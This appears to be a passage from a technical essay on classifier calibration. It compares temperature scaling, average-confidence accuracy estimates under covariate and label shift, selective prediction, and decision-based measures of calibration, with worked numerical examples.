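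In the target data, 84% of the images have the shadow. Under covariate shift, patients with and without the shadow are each as likely to be ill as before, so accuracy is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%. Under label shift, shadows are more common because 90% of the patients are now ill, so accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%.

| Kind of shift | True accuracy | Raw AC | AC after temperature scaling |
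|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 77% | 88% | 77% |
| Label shift | 88% | 88% | 77% |

Both rows use the same model, source data and unlabelled target images. Temperature scaling removes an 11-point error in one row and creates an error of the same size in the other. Importance weighting by input, as in PAPE, would estimate 77% accuracy in both rows, while weighting the source examples by class would estimate 88% in both.

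Target labels can answer the question, and Li and colleagues recommend collecting a small number when the shift may be severe. In this example, accuracy measured on 200 randomly chosen target images would have a standard deviation of at most 3 percentage points, which is usually small enough to distinguish 77% from 88%.

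## What calibration is for: single predictions and averages

Even if Guillory and colleagues were right that raw average confidence (AC) estimated accuracy on their targets better than temperature-scaled AC, it wouldn't follow that temperature scaling had made the confidences worse, because a correct average requires much less than calibration.

A two-class classifier might give half its predictions a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and be right on 70% of each half. Its average confidence (AC) is then 0.70, which exactly matches its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20, because every confidence is 20 percentage points too high or too low.

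With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change a confidence of 0.5, so the usual fit depends only on the other half of the predictions. The fitted temperature of 2.6 lowers their confidence from 0.9 to 0.7. This halves the ECE to 0.10, but it also lowers AC to 0.60, ten points below the true accuracy. AC had matched the true accuracy exactly before scaling, and there is no distribution shift in this example.

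Medical statisticians have separate names for these properties. *Calibration*, an article on models that predict patients' risks, lists four levels of increasing strictness. Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equals the overall rate of the event. AC needs only this level if the event is "this prediction is correct". Weak calibration also requires that the predictions are neither too extreme nor too moderate overall. Moderate calibration is the usual definition of calibration, and strong calibration requires it for every combination of patient characteristics. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* points out that each level implies the ones below it. Temperature scaling adjusts how extreme the confidences are and has no separate setting for their average. A correction with an offset, such as Platt scaling, could have given every prediction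 in the example a confidence of 0.7.

Real classifiers can also have a good average despite bad calibration. In experiments by Kivimäki and colleagues with a non-linear boundary, naive Bayes and logistic regression were both 80.1% accurate before any shift. The table shows their errors in percentage points, before and after isotonic regression.

| Classifier | Calibration error | Error of AC |
|---|---|---|
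| Naive Bayes | 21.4 → 0.4 | 2.1 → 1.2 |
| Logistic regression | 13.2 → 0.1 | 1.4 → 1.4 |

At 80% accuracy, the share of correct predictions in a batch of 500 differs from 80% by about 1.4 points on average by chance. So chance explains the whole error for logistic regression, and removing 13 points of calibration error did not improve the accuracy estimate. The raw estimate was already close because fitting a logistic regression normally makes the average predicted probability of a class match that class's share of the training data. This model predicted the more common class for every example, so its average confidence had to match its accuracy. Naive Bayes has no such guarantee, and its raw estimate was slightly further off.

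At the first step of the shift, accuracy fell to 65.8%, and the error of raw AC jumped to 14.7 points for naive Bayes and 14.3 for logistic regression. The error for logistic regression equals the fall in accuracy, so that model's average confidence had hardly changed.

In the extreme case, a model always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence. If it is right on 80% of the source data and always reports 0.8, it is perfectly calibrated there, and AC is exactly right. But AC would also estimate 80% on any other dataset, and a doctor could not use the model's confidences to choose which X-rays to check. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) uses a similar pair of predictors, both calibrated but only one informative, to distinguish calibration from usefulness.

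### Four uses of confidence

Whether a correction has improved the confidences depends on what someone wants to do with them.

| Use | What it needs | Can temperature scaling change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on one prediction | Confidence that matches the success rate in such cases | Yes |
| Choosing predictions to pass to a person | Lower confidence for wrong predictions than for right ones | Not with two classes, and usually only slightly with more |
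| Estimating accuracy on a dataset | Average confidence equal to accuracy on that dataset | Yes |
| Ordering datasets, or fitting a line from confidence to accuracy | Average confidence that rises and falls with accuracy | Yes, but sometimes by almost nothing |

**Acting on one prediction.** A doctor who treats a patient based on one prediction needs to know how often the model is right in similar cases. Calibration over the whole population may be too coarse for this. The X-ray model from earlier assigned 0.8 confidence to both sharp and blurred images, so a doctor who can see that an image is blurred should instead use the model's 70% success rate on blurred images. That rate still describes a group of similar images rather than a single one. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) warns that its own guarantee applies to the average loss over the population, not to individual decisions.

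**Choosing predictions to pass to a person.** Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 X-rays and a radiologist has time to check 20. If the predictions were ranked perfectly, the radiologist would check exactly the 20 mistakes. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure how far real classifiers fall short of this ideal. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of all three networks they tested on CIFAR-100 but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because averaging can change how the predictions are ranked.

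Earlier findings on this point conflict, as Rabanser and Papernot note. Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that calibration can make a model worse at choosing when to abstain, while Galil and colleagues found in 2023 that temperature scaling can help. Both can be true, since with three or more classes a temperature can reorder predictions by confidence, making the ranking better or worse. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), an extreme temperature of about 15 lowered from 84.1% to 78.9% the chance that a right prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one, averaged over ten networks.

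Ranking is enough if the radiologist checks a fixed number of images. If the radiologist instead checks every image with a confidence below 0.8, temperature scaling changes how many images are checked. Kivimäki and colleagues show how to predict the results of such a rule from calibrated confidences. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions are above the threshold, with an average confidence of 0.95, and the other 40 average 0.60. The hospital should expect 3 mistakes among the 60 that nobody checks and 24 correct predictions among the 40 that go to the radiologist. For these forecasts, average confidence must match accuracy on each side of the threshold, which is more than AC needs but less than full calibration.

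**Ordering datasets or fitting a line.** Some users only want to know where a model will do better or worse. Suppose its accuracy at three hospitals is 60%, 70% and 80%, and its average confidence is 90%, 92% and 94%. As an estimate of accuracy, average confidence is 30, 22 and 14 points too high, but it ranks the hospitals correctly and correlates perfectly with accuracy. A straight line fitted to these three hospitals would give an accuracy estimate of 75% for a fourth hospital where average confidence is 93%. The line corrects for any constant bias and for confidence that changes less than accuracy does.

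Fuller, Millard and Green (2022), in *Transfer Learning with Pretrained Remote Sensing Transformers*, measured this kind of correlation on satellite images. They used nine models that labelled each pixel as one of nine kinds of land cover, such as trees, crops or water. They trained each model separately on each of 14 biomes, including tundra, desert and mangroves, and tested each version on the other 13. They then computed the correlation between average confidence on a biome and accuracy there at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 3.

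For the best model, the correlation was 0.750 with raw confidence and 0.752 at the best temperature, 0.5. Some of the other models did better with temperatures above 1 and others below 1, and Fuller and colleagues note that choosing the best temperature would require target labels. The choice of model mattered far more than temperature did for the best model, since the weakest model's correlation was only 0.223. Confidence was still a useful signal, explaining 56% of the variation in the best model's accuracy, compared with 19% for a measure of how similar the biomes' images were.

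Fuller and colleagues misleadingly call this correlation "calibration". Subtracting 20 points from every average would leave the correlation unchanged but could make the calibration much worse. Their sweep therefore can't show whether temperature scaling would have improved AC's estimates.

Fitting a line also requires labelled datasets that resemble the target. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the line on natural shifts instead of corruptions, its error on ImageNet-A fell from 39 points to 29. A line fitted on one group of corruptions gave worse estimates than raw AC for two of the eight corruptions in the other group, both types of blur.

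### Estimation error as a test of calibration

There is a good case for testing calibration by the error of AC. A model that makes 1,000 predictions with an average confidence of 0.8 and gets only 600 right is miscalibrated on those data, even if its ECE was low on the source data. The test also measures how well AC estimates the model's accuracy, which the model's owner wants to know.

A large error on this test proves miscalibration, but passing doesn't prove that a model is calibrated, since logistic regression passed with a calibration error of 13.2 points. Guillory and colleagues wrote that calibration research evaluates individual predictions, whereas their own task "is focused on aggregate performance over an entire test set".

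Defenders of the test can answer by applying it to parts of the data. In the example with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, AC is right overall but off by 20 points in each half. A model is calibrated if AC is right at every confidence level. Estimation error on a whole dataset therefore does test calibration, but it is the weakest such test.

Critics can still object that a comparison based on whole datasets rewards errors that happen to offset each other. The offset gives a correct estimate of accuracy, but it may not last. If the share of predictions with confidence 0.9 falls from a half to a fifth, the rest have confidence 0.5, and 70% of each group are still correct, AC falls to 58% and is off by 12 points. AC would still be exactly right for a model that gave every prediction 0.7. The same problem arises when a model's underconfidence on the source happens to offset a shift. Without target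 labels, the model's owner cannot check whether the errors still offset each other.

*Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) makes a similar objection to ECE itself. It proposes MacroCE, the equally weighted average of how far confidence falls below 1 on correct predictions and how far it rises above 0 on wrong ones. In tests on question answering, raising the temperature increased the first gap and reduced the second, so MacroCE stayed constant while ECE changed drastically. The paper treats this as a flaw in temperature scaling that only MacroCE captures.

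But MacroCE mainly measures how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, which is different from calibration. A model that gives every prediction the same confidence $c$ scores $\frac{(1-c)+c}{2} = 0.5$, whether or not $c$ matches its accuracy. Good separation matters for passing predictions to a person, but it is little evidence that a dataset's average confidence is correct.

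### Judging calibration by the decision it serves

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) says that differences between predicted and true probabilities should count according to "the impact these differences have on decision makers". On this view, neither ECE nor the error of AC is the right standard.

The two-group classifier shows why. Suppose a hospital uses it for 100 patients, and treating a patient on a correct prediction gains 1 unit while treating on a wrong one loses 4. Treatment is then worthwhile only if the prediction has at least an 80% chance of being right. With raw confidences, the hospital treats the 50 patients for whom the model's confidence is 0.9. The model is right about 35 of them and wrong about 15, for a net loss of 25 units. After scaling with the same temperature that put the accuracy estimate off by ten points, no confidence is above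 0.7, so the hospital treats nobody and avoids this loss.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives perhaps the best general statement of this view. It considers a forecaster who doesn't know how people will use the forecasts. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella and someone deciding whether to cancel a concert need different levels of certainty about rain. The forecaster should therefore aim to keep everyone's regret low, where regret is what a person loses by trusting the forecasts instead of taking the best fixed action. Calibration guarantees this, while optimising a single score does not. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) makes the related point that anyone who wants the highest expected payoff can safely act on calibrated predictions as if they were the true probabilities.

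*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) measures miscalibration by the payoff people lose when they trust the predictions as they are rather than a corrected version. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the largest such loss over all decisions is at most twice the ECE. A low ECE therefore limits decision makers' losses as well as the error of AC.

Estimating accuracy fits into the same framework. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* examines whether a decision maker can compute the expected loss of a decision rule from the predictions alone. If the rule is to accept every predicted class and each mistake has a loss of 1, the computed loss is 1 minus average confidence and the true loss is 1 minus accuracy. AC is therefore correct exactly when the predictions give the true loss for this one rule and loss function. On this view, the 2021 and 2022 experiments tested calibration for one kind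 of decision maker.

The decision view doesn't always favour calibration, which is a serious difficulty for it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that miscalibrated forecasts can also give everyone low regret. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain, the correct long-run rate, with one who is certain and right on almost all days but slightly miscalibrated on the rest. The second forecaster's predictions are at least as good for every decision.

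More information does not always make up for miscalibration, though. Imagine forecasts of 95% and 5% that are right on only 60% of days. They contain more information than a constant 50%, but someone who bets on rain, winning 1 if it rains and losing 9 if it doesn't, would bet at 95% and lose 3 per bet on average. With the constant forecast, the same person would never bet. (Feng and colleagues illustrate this point with forecasts of 99% when it always rains and 1% when it never does. Their example fails, because acting on those forecasts is never worse than acting on 50%.)

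Feng and colleagues also tested six common corrections on language models' forecasts of the weather and Bitcoin prices. Several often made the forecasts less useful for decisions even when they reduced ECE, so a fall in ECE does not prove that forecasts have improved. Fitting the corrections, including temperature scaling, with a penalty for lost usefulness reduced the harm.

Supporters of calibration can reply that forecasts can be calibrated without losing information. Replacing each forecast with the true success rate behind it keeps the information and never makes a decision worse for someone who acts on it. In the betting example, forecasts of 60% and 40% would stop the losing bets. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that this doesn't make the forecasts equally valuable to everyone, but they don't have to be equally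 valuable for the replacement to be safe. The more important limit is that a hospital with new patients and no labels doesn't know the true success rates for those patients.
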